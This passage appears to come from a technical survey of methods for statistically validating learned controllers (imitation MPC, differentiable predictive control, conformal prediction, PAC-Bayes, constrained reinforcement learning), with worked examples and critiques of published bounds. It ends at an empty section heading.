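Engineers often want to compare several controllers before choosing one. Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2021), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, show how to do this on one fixed sample. To compare M controllers and allow each of them up to r failed runs, it is enough to take

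N ≥ (1/ε) · (r + ℓ + √(2rℓ)), with ℓ = ln(M/δ),

where ε is the largest acceptable failure probability. Any controller with at most r failures then meets the limit, and with confidence 1 − δ this holds for all M at once.

Karg and colleagues use the example of a kite that tows a boat and must stay at least 100 metres above the water. Four networks imitate MPC designs with margins of 0, 2, 4 and 6 metres above this limit. For ε = 2%, δ = 10⁻⁶ and three allowed failures, comparing the four networks requires 1,388 simulated flights, only 91 more than testing a single controller. The networks kept the kite above the limit in 660, 1,380, 1,385 and 1,387 flights respectively. Karg and colleagues chose the network with the 4-metre margin because it passed the test and its kite pulled slightly harder than with the 6-metre margin.

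This test checks directly for violations instead of comparing the network with MPC, so it needs no solver. The random draw includes wind, sensor noise and estimation errors as well as the initial state. However, each flight lasts 60 seconds, and the result does not cover later behaviour. The result from Hertneck and colleagues covers all future time because their trajectories end in a set where the linear rule takes over.

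Karg and colleagues also tested the 4-metre network under three other distributions of starts, wind and glide ratio. It failed in one, one and three of 1,388 flights, although two of these distributions can exceed the ranges assumed in the design. Delays did more harm. The network with the 6-metre margin violated the limit in 14 flights instead of one when each input arrived 65 milliseconds late. The original test allowed only three failures, so the network would not have passed it with this delay. Fourteen failures still support a failure probability of at most 2%, but with about 99.7% confidence instead of 99.9999%.

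### The imitation error and outside disturbances share one allowance

The reactor tests of Hertneck and colleagues included no outside disturbance. Suppose that the coolant valve has an error v of its own. The MPC design then needs

|imitation error| + |v| ≤ η,

but the validation lets the imitation error use all of η. A network whose error reaches 0.004 passes, and leaves 0.0011 for the valve, less than a tenth of one per cent of its range. A valve error also takes the reactor through states that the undisturbed tests may not have visited, where the imitation may be worse. The 99% figure therefore does not carry over to a disturbed reactor. According to Alsmeier and colleagues, Nubert and colleagues later extended the method to tracking on a robot arm, with a test that counts the imitation error and the model error together.

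Alsmeier and colleagues allow for outside disturbances separately from the network's imitation error. Their reactor runs at constant temperature and has four states, the concentrations of substances A, B, C and D. Each must stay between 0.05 and 0.45 moles per litre, with a target of 0.25. The input is the concentration of A in the feed, between 1.0 and 1.5. The MPC design tolerates an imitation error of ε = 0.05, a tenth of the input range (here ε is the size of an error, not a probability). Such an error moves the next state by at most 0.0025. The design adds 0.001 for outside disturbances, so it withstands 0.0035 in total.

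### Covering the state space with training data

To show that the imitation error stays below ε at a state x, Alsmeier and colleagues compare x with a nearby training state x*. Write κ for the MPC rule and κ_NN for the network. By the triangle inequality,

|κ(x) − κ_NN(x)| ≤ |κ(x) − κ(x*)| + |κ(x*) − κ_NN(x*)| + |κ_NN(x*) − κ_NN(x)|.

The middle term is the error on a training point, which the engineer can check and which is at most some ε_D. The other two terms measure how much each rule changes between x and x*. If L_MPC and L_NN are Lipschitz constants for the two rules, the total is at most

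(L_MPC + L_NN) · |x − x*| + ε_D.

This is no larger than ε if

|x − x*| ≤ (ε − ε_D) / (L_MPC + L_NN).

If every state is within this distance of a training point, the error is therefore bounded everywhere, including at untested states.

In the reactor example, ε_D is 0.01, L_MPC is 3.1531 and L_NN is 3.5, so the permitted distance is 0.04/6.6531 = 0.0060. In four dimensions, a square grid with this spacing is just fine enough to put every point within the permitted distance of a grid point. The range of 0.4 then takes 67 points per axis, or about 20 million in total. Alsmeier and colleagues need to cover only the part of the box that the robust MPC never leaves, which they estimate on a coarser grid. They trained on 6,417,883 points. Their solver averages 21 milliseconds per problem, so solving that many takes about 37 hours.

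The training procedure enforces L_NN. Multiplying the norms of a network's weight matrices and the slopes of its activation functions gives an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. Whenever a training step pushes this bound above 3.5, the procedure scales the weights down. The final bound was 3.4999, and the largest error on the training data was 0.0014, well below the permitted 0.01.

Alsmeier and colleagues then simulated 100 runs of 160 steps with random disturbances. The network violated no limit, and its largest imitation error over the 16,000 steps was 0.00086, about 1/58 of the tolerance. The network took 0.59 milliseconds on average to compute each input, 35 times faster than the solver.

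The simulations add little to the proof. Even if all 100 starts counted as random draws, 100 successes would show only that the failure probability is below 4.5%, at 99% confidence. The reactor would also return to its target from nearby states during an 80-minute run without any feedback, unlike the reactor in the 2018 paper. With a constant feed of 1.25, the linearised reactor equations are stable at the target, and small deviations fade at a rate of at least 0.1 per minute.

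### What the coverage certificate leaves open

Unlike L_NN, which is a proven bound, L_MPC is an estimate. Alsmeier and colleagues measured the slope of the MPC rule at 10,000 points, and the rule could be steeper between them. The good fit on the training data leaves some room for error in this estimate. With a training error of 0.0014 instead of 0.01, the tolerance of 0.05 would still hold for any L_MPC up to about 4.6, which is 45% above the estimate. The Lipschitz constants of the plant, which determine how far the design must tighten the limits, are also numerical estimates.

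The situation is better for explicit MPC, where engineers compute the control rule in advance as an exact formula. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) notes that mixed-integer optimisation can then compute exactly both the worst imitation error and that error's Lipschitz constant.

Every state also needs a nearby training point in the same smooth region of the MPC rule. The rule is smooth within regions where the same limits are active, but it may bend or jump between them, and the inequality for κ(x) and κ(x*) applies only if x and x* lie in the same smooth region. For example, if the MPC input jumps from −1 to 1 at some state, a network with a bounded slope is wrong by at least 1 on one side of the jump, however dense the data. Because the regions can have any shape and size, no grid spacing computed from the formula ensures that every state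 has a training point in its own region. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the spacing to heuristics or tuning. In the reactor example, they used the full permitted distance.

The main theorem assumes that such training points exist and concludes that the closed loop stays feasible and input-to-state stable "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. The proof breaks down at states where the MPC rule is not smooth, but Alsmeier and colleagues assume that these states fill no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. If every step adds fresh random noise with a continuous distribution, the probability of landing on such a state is zero.

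This is weaker than a deterministic robust guarantee. The robust MPC tolerates a constant push of 0.001, but the theorem for the network does not cover such a push because it is not fresh noise. In practice this exception probably matters less than the coverage condition, since a disturbance would have to move the state onto a set of zero volume for the exception to apply, whereas a missed region could have positive volume.

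The tightening in this design is cruder than the one from 2018. It assumes that deviations may grow by a factor of L = 1.11 at every step and relies on no correction along the way. After n steps, the allowance is

0.0035 · (Lⁿ − 1) / (L − 1),

which is 0.05 after nine steps and removes about a quarter of each concentration's range. Over 180 steps, the formula gives a value in the millions. Alsmeier and colleagues plan only ten steps ahead, which is enough for their reactor.

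### The price of coverage

The number of test trajectories that Hoeffding's inequality requires does not depend on the number of states, whereas the number of points in a covering grid grows exponentially with the number of states. The 2018 training grid has 1,600 points per axis, or about 2.6 million in two dimensions before infeasible states are removed. The same spacing in four dimensions gives 6.6 × 10¹² points. Even at 21 milliseconds each, solving the MPC problem at all of them would take one processor about 4,300 years.

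Alsmeier and colleagues can handle four dimensions because their tolerance is wide and their MPC rule changes slowly with the state, so 67 grid points per axis are enough. A six-state plant with the same number per axis would need 9 × 10¹⁰ points.

| | Hertneck and colleagues | Alsmeier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| States | 2 | 4 |
| Target without feedback | Unstable | Stable |
| Permitted imitation error, as share of input range | 0.26% | 10% |
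| Slope of the control rule | About 112 near the target | About 3.2 (estimate) |
| Training points | 1.6 million | 6.4 million |
| Evidence for the error bound | 34,980 random trajectories | Distance to training data and Lipschitz constants |

The slope of 112 comes from the linear rule that Hertneck and colleagues use near the target. If their MPC rule and network are about as steep there, the coverage condition permits a distance of at most 0.0051/224, or 0.000023, even if the network fits the training data perfectly. Covering the two-dimensional square would then take about 150 million grid points, nearly sixty times as many as they used. Their training grid therefore could not have certified their network this way, although the network passed almost every random test.

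Engineers can use less data by sampling only states the system is likely to reach. Karg and colleagues trained some kite-control networks on 80,000 states from MPC trajectories and others on 80,000 states from the whole feasible space. On new MPC trajectories, the networks trained on trajectories had a mean squared error of 0.009, compared with 0.164 for the others. However, a disturbance can push the kite away from such trajectories, into states where a coverage certificate would not apply.

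### A backup plan in place of an accurate network

Clement and colleagues need no bound on the imitation error. They build on a design by Hose and colleagues in which the network outputs a complete plan instead of a single input. A safety filter simulates the plan on the model. It accepts the plan if the predicted states and inputs respect all limits, the last state lies in the terminal set, and the cost is no higher than that of a stored backup plan plus a small tolerance. Otherwise it applies the backup, which is the unused part of the previous plan followed by one input from the linear rule. On the nominal plant, the backup remains valid, so the limits hold and the state converges for any network, even an untrained one, provided a valid plan is available at the start.

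Near the target, both plans have a cost close to zero, and a filter without tolerance rejects the network's plans over tiny differences. On a simulated robot arm, such a filter accepted only 4.4% of them. Clement and colleagues let the tolerance rise to at most 90% of the cost incurred in the previous step, so the cost of the selected plan still falls by at least 10% of that step's cost. With this tolerance, the filter accepted 97.1% of plans, and the proof of convergence still holds.

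They tested the method on four simulated plants, using networks trained without example MPC solutions. The networks violated constraints in 0.6% to 7.0% of runs without the filter and in none with it. Much of this success is due to the backup. When the first plan came from the MPC solver, following the backup alone gave a control cost at most 1.6% higher than MPC's. The network was more useful when the first plan was poor, reducing the excess control cost on the robot arm from 71% to 5%.

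The guarantee covers only the nominal plant. If a disturbance moves the state away from the prediction, the backup starts from the wrong state and may violate the limits. Constraint tightening solves this problem in the reactor designs. For two of the four plants, a quadcopter and a chain of masses, Clement and colleagues checked the properties of the terminal set only on samples.

Exact MPC can also be fragile to measurement noise. In the robot arm test, errors of up to one milliradian in the joint angles and one milliradian per second in the joint speeds lowered its success rate by 49 percentage points. The network, without the filter, kept its success rate of 91% with errors ten times as large.

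## Policies trained by differentiating through a model

Differentiable predictive control (DPC), a method from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, needs no solved MPC problems as training examples, whereas the reactor networks learned from millions of them. Clement and colleagues needed none either. Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie describe DPC in *Learning Constrained Parametric Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2024) and in an earlier preprint, *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2022). In DPC, a computer simulates the network and a model of the plant together, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to improve the simulated trajectories.

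A DPC policy has no exact MPC solution for comparison, so a stability proof cannot carry over from MPC as it did for the reactor networks. The preprint argues that MPC theory would still apply if training came close to the global optimum, but it calls this a strong assumption, so in practice the guarantee comes from testing.

### From simulated runs to gradients

Training begins with a sample of starting states. From each one the computer simulates N steps of

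u_k = π_θ(x_k), x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)

and adds up

ℓ(x_k, u_k) + Q_h · (penalty for violated state limits) + Q_g · (penalty for violated input limits).

Here ℓ is an ordinary control cost, such as the squared distance from the target. Each penalty is zero inside the limits and grows outside them. Another term can penalise the distance from the target at the last step.

A small change in the weights alters the first input, which alters the next state, which alters every later input and state. Since the model is differentiable, standard neural-network software can apply the chain rule backwards through the whole simulation to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight. Model-free reinforcement learning has to estimate this gradient from rewards.

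One step of the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with |u| ≤ 1, shows how the penalties work. Let the start be x = 2 and the policy u = −θx with θ = 0.7. The input is −1.4, which breaks the limit, and the next state is 1. Let the loss be the squared next state plus Q(|u| − 1)². Its derivative with respect to θ is

−4 + 1.6Q.

With Q = 1 this is negative, so gradient descent raises θ and pushes the input further past its limit. With Q = 10 it is positive and θ falls. The loss is lowest at |u| = (2.4 + Q)/(1 + Q), which is 1.7 for Q = 1, 1.13 for Q = 10 and 1.014 for Q = 100. A larger weight shrinks the violation but never removes it, because a squared penalty has almost no slope near the limit. In the preprint, Drgoňa and colleagues square their penalties and acknowledge that training on such a loss does not guarantee that the constraints are satisfied.

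Their examples include a linear model of a vertical-takeoff aircraft moving in a plane. It has six states (two positions, two velocities, the tilt and its rate) and two thruster forces, all limited to the range from −5 to 5. They trained a network with four layers of 20 units to plan ten steps of 0.2 seconds. With 3,000 starting points, training took 241 seconds. Training a network of the same architecture to imitate MPC took 796 seconds, including 78 seconds spent solving MPC problems. The DPC policy stayed further from the thrust limits and settled slightly later.

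### The theorem and the match between model and plant

To validate a policy, Drgoňa and colleagues simulate the closed loop from m random starts. A run is stable if its last state lies in a terminal set around the target, and it satisfies the constraints if it never breaks a limit along the way. As in the 2018 reactor tests, they use Hoeffding's inequality to compute a lower bound on the probability of success. The bound is the share of successful runs minus an allowance that shrinks as m grows. By their theorem, if the bound reaches a chosen level, then with confidence 1 − δ the policy's probability of success is at least that level for starts from the same distribution.

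The most important assumption is that the model matches the plant exactly. The preprint lists this assumption and the journal version doesn't, but all its tests are still run on the model, so the theorem still applies only to the model. In the 2018 reactor design, the MPC tolerated input errors up to a fixed size, so a passing trajectory kept some distance from failure. A DPC run passes even if it touches a limit, and the smallest model error could then make it fail.

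The theorem also assumes a controller and a Lyapunov function V for the terminal set. In the journal version, this controller can be a linear rule instead of the network, in which case long-run stability follows only if that rule takes over once the state enters the set. The stated condition, V(x⁺) ≤ V(x), prevents the state from drifting away but doesn't guarantee that it reaches the target, because V can stay constant.

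A model error can cause many failures on the real plant without affecting tests run on the model. In the earlier one-dimensional example, with starts between −4.9 and 4.9, every run on the model x⁺ = 1.2x + u succeeds, however many the engineer simulates. If the real growth factor is 1.25, an error of 4%, the largest input can offset the growth only up to |x| = 1/0.25 = 4. The 18.4% of starts beyond that limit diverge.

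The preprint includes an experiment on model error but no guarantee that covers it. The plant is a building model with four temperatures and one heat input. Drgoňa and colleagues multiplied the entries of its state matrix by random factors close to 1 and added noise to the temperatures. Over a simulated week, the DPC policy violated no limits. The average violation was 1.106 for ordinary MPC and 0.066 for a robust MPC design. DPC used 36% more energy than the robust design because it kept a wider margin.

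These random factors changed at every step. A permanently wrong heat-loss coefficient, like the constant push in the first section, could do more harm. A version of DPC that learned the building model from data and kept updating it had an average violation of 0.053 under the same perturbations.

Tests on hardware reflect any error in the model. Drgoňa, Kis and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Predictive Control*, used a Raspberry Pi, a small and inexpensive computer, to run a DPC policy on a laboratory device. The validation theorem would apply to such a device if the m test runs were done on it instead of in simulation, but thousands of physical runs are rarely practical.

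### Two problems in the validation

The preprint's validation algorithm draws m starts, trains the network on them and then tests it on the same starts. If the test fails, the algorithm draws a larger sample and repeats all three steps. The journal version has the same order of steps.

Like the simple calculation in the first section, Hoeffding's inequality needs test runs that were not used in training. A network could memorise good inputs for the m training starts, fail everywhere else and still get a perfect score when tested on those starts. A network of this size trained on thousands of starts is unlikely to do so, but the inequality does not rule it out. This is easy to fix by drawing new starts for the test after training. δ must also be divided among repeated attempts, as in the reactor case.

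The preprint's score is also flawed because it averages two marks for each run, one for stability and one for constraint satisfaction. If every run is stable but 2% break a limit, the average is 0.99, although only 98% of runs pass both tests. In general, an average of at least 0.99 means that the two failure rates add up to at most 2%, which guarantees only that the probability of passing both tests is at least 0.98. The journal version fixes this by multiplying the marks, so a run scores 1 only if it passes both tests.

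The published results seem to have avoided the first problem as well. Drgoňa and colleagues trained policies on 1,000 to 5,000 starts and tested them in 7,000 simulated runs, which suggests that they drew new starts for the test. The allowance in Hoeffding's inequality was 0.02, so the bound could not exceed 0.98 even if every run succeeded.

| Training starts | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
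|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound for DPC | 0.9590 | 0.9789 | 0.9793 | 0.9785 | 0.9791 |
| Bound for imitation of MPC | 0.9775 | 0.9781 | 0.9776 | 0.9742 | 0.9770 |

A bound of 0.9793 means the runs scored 0.9993 on average. Except for the DPC policy with the least training data, the policies are therefore hard to distinguish, and their bounds mostly reflect the number of test runs. The journal version dropped the aircraft example but appears to have kept the preprint's figures. If these figures still use the averaged score, 0.9793 supports a probability of about 0.959 for stability and constraint satisfaction together.

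### Many runs from few samples

In *Learning Stochastic Parametric Differentiable Predictive Control Policies*, Drgoňa, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022) add random disturbances to the model. They draw m scenarios for the starting state and any task parameters, such as the position of an obstacle, and s scenarios for the disturbance. They combine these into m × s runs, which they treat as independent when applying Hoeffding's inequality. In their first example, m is 3,333 and s is 10, which gives 33,330 runs.

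Two runs from the same start are not independent, because a hopeless start makes all ten of its runs fail. Hoeffding's inequality still applies if every start has its own ten disturbance sequences. Each start's share of successes then lies between 0 and 1 and is independent of the others. But this gives 3,333 independent values instead of 33,330, so the allowance at 99% confidence rises from 0.009 to 0.028.

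If all starts share the same ten disturbance sequences, the evidence is much weaker. Suppose some sequences make the controller fail from every start and the others never do. If a random sequence has a 37% chance of being bad, a sample of ten contains no bad ones about 1% of the time, and all 33,330 runs then succeed. A perfect record therefore supports only a success probability of at least 63%, at 99% confidence. Drgoňa and colleagues number the disturbances in their formulas as if all starts shared them, but their description of the first example suggests ten new sequences for each start. Drawing a new start and a new disturbance sequence for every run would avoid the problem without adding runs.

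In the preprint of this work, Drgoňa and colleagues report a success probability of at least 0.9951 with 99% confidence for the first example. Hoeffding's inequality would give a lower bound of at most 0.9911 at that confidence, even if all 33,330 runs were independent and successful. They set δ to 0.99, but 99% confidence requires a δ of 0.01, so the stated bound holds with 1% confidence.

The figure also conflicts with the plant itself, which is

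x₁⁺ = 1.2x₁ + x₂ + u + noise, x₂⁺ = x₂ + 0.5u + noise, with |u| ≤ 1.

Without noise, the combination z = x₁ + 5x₂ obeys z⁺ = 1.2z + 3.5u. As in the one-dimensional plant, the input can stop z from growing only while z is small, here while |z| is below 3.5/0.2 = 17.5. If both states start uniformly between −10 and 10, as the text specifies, only 35% of starts meet this condition. No controller that respects the input limit could stabilise 99.5% of starts, and the small noise in the example changes this very little. The score must have come from other starts or from a looser test than the text describes.

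### When the conditions in use differ from the tests

Even a correct bound concerns only the distribution D of the tests. Distribution shift replaces D by another distribution D′, and the total variation distance limits how much this can matter. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event:

TV(D, D′) = max over events A of |D(A) − D′(A)|.

"The run succeeds" is one such event, so its probability can fall by at most TV(D, D′). If the distance is 0.05, a 99% guarantee falls to 94%, with the same confidence. The failure rate can rise from 1% to 6%, which happens if all the probability that moves goes to conditions under which the policy fails.

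For the one-dimensional plant without disturbance, suppose test starts are drawn uniformly between −4.9 and 4.9, but deployment starts are drawn uniformly between −5.1 and 5.1. About 3.9% of deployment starts lie outside the test range, which is also the total variation distance between the two distributions. Every start in the test range succeeds, so at least 96.1% of deployment starts must succeed. The true figure is 98.0%, because starts between −5 and 5 converge.

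The distance must be between distributions of whole runs. If the disturbance at each step comes independently from a distribution at distance 0.05 from the tested one, the distance over 20 steps can reach 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. To keep it below 0.05 for the whole run, the distance per step must be at most about 0.0025.

Total variation also does not measure how far conditions move. If the tests had no disturbance and the plant in use has a constant push of 0.2, the two distributions have no outcome in common. Their distance is then 1, the largest possible value, as it would be for a push of 0.001. The bound therefore guarantees nothing, although 90.8% of starts still converge with the push of 0.2.

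The Wasserstein distance measures instead how far probability must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. For the constant push it is 0.2. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2024) use it in *Distributionally Robust Policy and Lyapunov-Certificate Learning* for plants of the form

ẋ = f(x, u) + W(x, u)ξ,

where ξ contains uncertain parameters such as errors in mass or friction. They have some samples of ξ but do not know its distribution. They consider every distribution within a chosen distance r of the sampled one and require that, under each of them, the Lyapunov function decreases with high probability. The network and the Lyapunov function train together on a loss that includes a sufficient condition for this.

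The method uses the average of V̇ over the worst share ε of outcomes. If that average is negative, V increases with probability at most ε. Because V̇ is linear in ξ, a shift of size r in the distribution of ξ can raise this average by at most r/ε times the slope of V̇, which happens when all the movement occurs within the worst share. A smaller ε therefore requires a larger safety margin. The engineer has to choose r, and the guarantee does not apply if the real parameters have shifted further.

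### A bound from ranked errors

Conformal prediction gives a bound from test errors without a model of the noise. Suppose an engineer lets a finished policy control the real plant in 99 runs and records, for each run, the largest gap between the predicted and the measured state. One more run will add a hundredth gap. If the order of the runs carries no information, each of the hundred is equally likely to have the largest gap. With probability at least 99%, the next gap is therefore no larger than the biggest of the first 99. For n runs and a permitted failure probability ε, the general rule takes the gap with rank

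(n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up,

counting from the smallest.

If the predicted trajectory always stays at least this far inside the limits, the real trajectory stays within them with probability 99%. The bound accounts for model error, which tests on the model cannot detect, and needs far fewer runs than the simulated validations.

The main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the runs, including the new one, is equally likely. Independent runs under constant conditions satisfy it, but runs on a motor that is wearing out do not. Successive errors within one run do not satisfy it either, so the engineer records a single number per run. The policy must also stay the same. If the engineer uses the bound to tighten the limits and then retrains the network, the new policy visits different states, where the model may be worse, and gaps measured under the old policy are no longer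 comparable with those under the new one.

The 99% is also an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, including the 99 calibration runs. For a particular set of 99 runs, the probability that the next gap stays within the bound may be lower. If the gaps vary continuously, the chance of drawing a set for which it is below 99% is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. With 99% confidence, the engineer can claim only that the next gap will stay within the bound with probability at least 95.5%. Raising that to 99% at the same confidence takes 459 calibration runs, as many as the first section's calculation for successful test runs would require.

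### Stability from structure and performance from statistics

Another approach, PAC-Bayes (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), lets an engineer train and evaluate on the same data, but the bound becomes looser the more the data influenced the choice of controller. Before training, the engineer chooses a probability distribution over controllers, called the prior. Training produces a second distribution, the posterior, which gives more weight to controllers with low cost. The engineer then draws one controller at random from the posterior and uses it.

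Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025) apply this idea in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*. Let the data consist of S independent disturbance sequences, and let the cost of a run lie between 0 and C. For a controller θ with density p(θ) under the prior and q(θ) under the posterior, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true average cost ≤ cost on the data + (1/λ) · [ln(q(θ)/p(θ)) + ln(1/δ)] + λC²/(8S).

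The number λ balances the last two terms, and the engineer has to fix it before seeing the data.

With C = 1, S = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and the best λ, the extra terms come to 0.048 if the posterior equals the prior, meaning the data had no influence. This is exactly what the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives for fresh test runs. If training made the drawn controller e⁵ (about 148) times as probable, the extra terms come to 0.069. For a factor of e⁵⁰⁰, which is possible for a network with many weights, they come to 0.50, half the range of the cost. A useful bound therefore requires a good prior or a lot of data.

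The bound covers the average cost, and a quadratic cost has no upper limit, so Boroujeni and colleagues replace a cost L with C · tanh(L/γ), which is nearly proportional to L for small values and levels off at C. A disastrous run then adds little more to the average than a bad one. This average could not convincingly guarantee stability, and they do not use it for that.

Stability comes from the structure of the controller instead. At each step the controller computes the disturbance from the model,

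ŵ_t = x_t − f(x_{t−1}, u_{t−1}),

and a network M turns the sequence of these values into the input u_t. If the model is exact, ŵ_t is the true disturbance, which does not depend on anything the controller did. There is then no feedback through M that could build up. The engineer chooses an architecture for M that turns every disturbance sequence of finite size into an input sequence of finite size. If the plant is stable by itself, or a simpler controller has already stabilised it, the states remain finite too. This holds for every choice of weights, so every controller under the prior and the posterior is stable.

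This method guarantees stability on the model, whereas a DPC policy may be unstable from some starting states, and the tests only limit how many. The statistical guarantees here cover only the controller's performance, including how well it respects limits on the state, because those limits enter through the cost. The method assumes disturbances of finite size, which excludes Gaussian noise that continues forever, as Boroujeni and colleagues point out.

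This proof, too, needs an exact model. Let the model be x_t = 0.5x_{t−1} + u_{t−1} + w_t and let M be the simple rule u_t = −12ŵ_t, which is stable on the model. If the actuator of the real plant is 10% too strong, the controller computes ŵ_t = w_t + 0.1u_{t−1}, which includes part of its own last input. The rule becomes

u_t = −12w_t − 1.2u_{t−1},

and the input grows by a fifth at every step. With a factor below 10 instead of 12, the loop would remain stable under this error. A limit on how strongly M reacts can therefore restore the guarantee, provided that the engineer knows a bound on the model error.

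## Reinforcement learning with a limit on average cost

The PAC-Bayes bound covers only an average cost, and stability comes from the controller's structure. Most "safe" reinforcement learning also bounds an average cost, but without such a structure. The controller is trained over many episodes, which are runs of limited length, usually in a simulator. Every step that breaks a limit adds to a cost, and the controller is trained to keep the expected cost per episode below a threshold. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most methods use a cumulative cost of this kind. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, still defines safety this way.

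### An adjustable penalty

The training problem is

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,
J_c(π) = average over episodes of Σ γᵏ · c(x_k, u_k).

J_r is the average total reward, c is typically 1 for a step that breaks a limit and 0 otherwise, and d is the threshold. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later violations count less. With γ = 0.995, a violation at step 300 counts 22% as much as one at the start.

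Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the popularity of this formulation to the fact that cost and reward have the same form. An algorithm that maximises reward can therefore also maximise reward minus λ times cost. In the shortcut example of the first section, the engineer fixed λ in advance. Lagrangian methods adjust it during training by solving

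min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d).

After each round of episodes, the algorithm updates

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_c − d)),

where η is a small step size. The penalty rises while the average cost is above the threshold and falls while it is below.

Suppose a safe route earns 10 per episode, and a shortcut earns 12 but causes 100 violations. The threshold is d = 1, and the policy takes the shortcut in a share p of episodes. Ignoring the discount, the objective is

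10 + 2p − λ · (100p − 1).

The best policy always takes the shortcut when λ is below 0.02 and never takes it when λ is above 0.02. With η = 0.001, one round of shortcuts raises λ from 0 to 0.099, and it then takes about 80 rounds without shortcuts to bring λ back down to 0.02, below which the shortcut is the best choice again. To damp such swings, *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) sets λ with a PID controller, which responds to the current excess cost, its sum over time and its rate of change.

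The best policy that meets the threshold takes the shortcut in exactly 1% of episodes. Each of those episodes has 100 violations, so the average is 1 per episode. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that whenever some unsafe policy earns more reward than the best permitted one, an optimal policy that can randomise at the start of each episode uses up its whole cost allowance. If it had any allowance left, it could raise its average reward by switching to the unsafe policy in a small fraction of episodes.

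### On average, with high probability, for every disturbance

Let C be the number of violations in an episode of T steps. From weakest to strongest, the usual requirements are

on average: E[C] ≤ d
with high probability: P(C ≥ 1) ≤ δ
for every disturbance: C = 0 for all starts in X and all disturbances in W.

The first two are related by

P(C ≥ 1) ≤ E[C] ≤ T · P(C ≥ 1).

The left-hand inequality, which Wachi and colleagues also use, gives no information when d is 1 or more, since a policy with one violation in every episode meets that threshold. To guarantee a violation in at most 1% of episodes, the engineer would have to set d = 0.01, which can be much stricter than necessary. A policy that fails in only one episode out of 1,000, but for 300 steps, averages 0.3 violations per episode and would not pass. Conversely, if episodes last 300 steps, limiting failures to 1% of episodes keeps the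 average to at most 3 violations per episode. Which requirement is stricter therefore depends on the numbers, but with thresholds of 1 or 5 violations per episode, the limit on the average is weaker.

Limiting the average cost also gives a weaker probabilistic guarantee than requiring every step of an episode to be safe. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) notes that meeting the limit on average over time is necessary but not sufficient for safety. For example, if 99% of steps are safe, every 300-step episode can still contain three violations.

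Wachi and colleagues also describe constraints that must hold with probability 1, but this probability is taken over the training environment's distribution. If the simulator has perfect sensors, a policy can meet its limits with probability 1 there and break them when a sensor is slightly wrong. By contrast, a proof that holds for every disturbance in W also holds for any distribution on W.

Training can also aim directly at the high-probability requirement. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give each episode a single mark for whether every state was safe and limit the share of unsafe episodes. They prove that this share stays close to its limit throughout training with high probability, provided that each update uses enough episodes. For a policy with n weights, the number required is at least

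N = 2nB² · ln(4n/δ) / ε²,

where B bounds each component of the gradient estimate, ε is a permitted error and δ the permitted failure probability per update. With 10,000 weights, B = 1, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, N is about 30 million episodes per update, and the share of unsafe episodes could still exceed its limit by more than 10 percentage points. The resulting policies ran on a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training, but Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments did not meet all the assumptions of the theory.

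### Sensor errors during use

A policy that meets its cost limit in the simulator may receive slightly wrong measurements in use. Its input is then

u = π(x + e), with every component of e between −ε and ε,

while the plant continues to evolve from the true state x. Earlier research had shown that such errors can greatly reduce a policy's reward. Liu and colleagues were among the first to examine what they do to its safety.

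Liu and colleagues trained simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants" with a Lagrangian method and a cost limit of 5. In the Run tasks, the robots earn reward for speed but must stay in a corridor and below a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, they earn reward for following a circle that extends beyond the permitted area. The researchers then searched for harmful errors, including ones that raise the cost and ones that raise the reward. Errors that raise the reward can do harm because any policy that earns more than the best permitted one must exceed the cost limit.

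The remedy was to train new policies while applying such errors. The table compares ordinary policies with policies trained against errors that raise the reward. The worst cost is the highest average cost under any of five kinds of error, with each average taken over 50 episodes for each of five trained policies.

| Task | Largest error | Ordinary policy: cost without errors | Ordinary policy: worst cost | Adversarially trained policy: worst cost | Reward given up without errors |
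|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRun | 0.05 | 0.2 | 184.1 | 0.04 | 11% |
| DroneRun | 0.025 | 0.0 | 79.0 | 6.6 | 35% |
| AntRun | 0.025 | 1.3 | 120.7 | 1.6 | 15% |
| CarCircle | 0.05 | 1.3 | 89.2 | 2.2 | 39% |
| DroneCircle | 0.025 | 4.6 | 42.0 | 12.3 | 49% |
| AntCircle | 0.025 | 4.5 | 80.6 | 5.7 | 34% |

Adversarial training removed most of the added cost, but in three of the six tasks the worst cost remained above the limit of 5. In theory, a policy that meets the limit under the most harmful sensor error within the bound is guaranteed to meet it under all the others, though only on average over starts. In practice, the search only approximates the most harmful error. CarCircle policies trained against errors chosen to raise cost had an average cost of 1.4 under those errors and 9.0 under errors chosen to raise reward.

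Liu and colleagues also prove a bound for policies that react smoothly to their input. Let ρ be the largest total variation distance between the policy's distributions of actions with and without the sensor error. If each violation costs 1 and γ is 0.995, the discounted cost rises by at most about

400ρ · (200 + 159,200ρ).

Limiting the increase to 5 requires ρ to be no larger than 0.00006. At ρ = 0.01 the bound is about 7,000, but the discounted cost can never exceed 200, so the bound is useless for a policy that reacts noticeably to its sensors.

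### The 2026 tests

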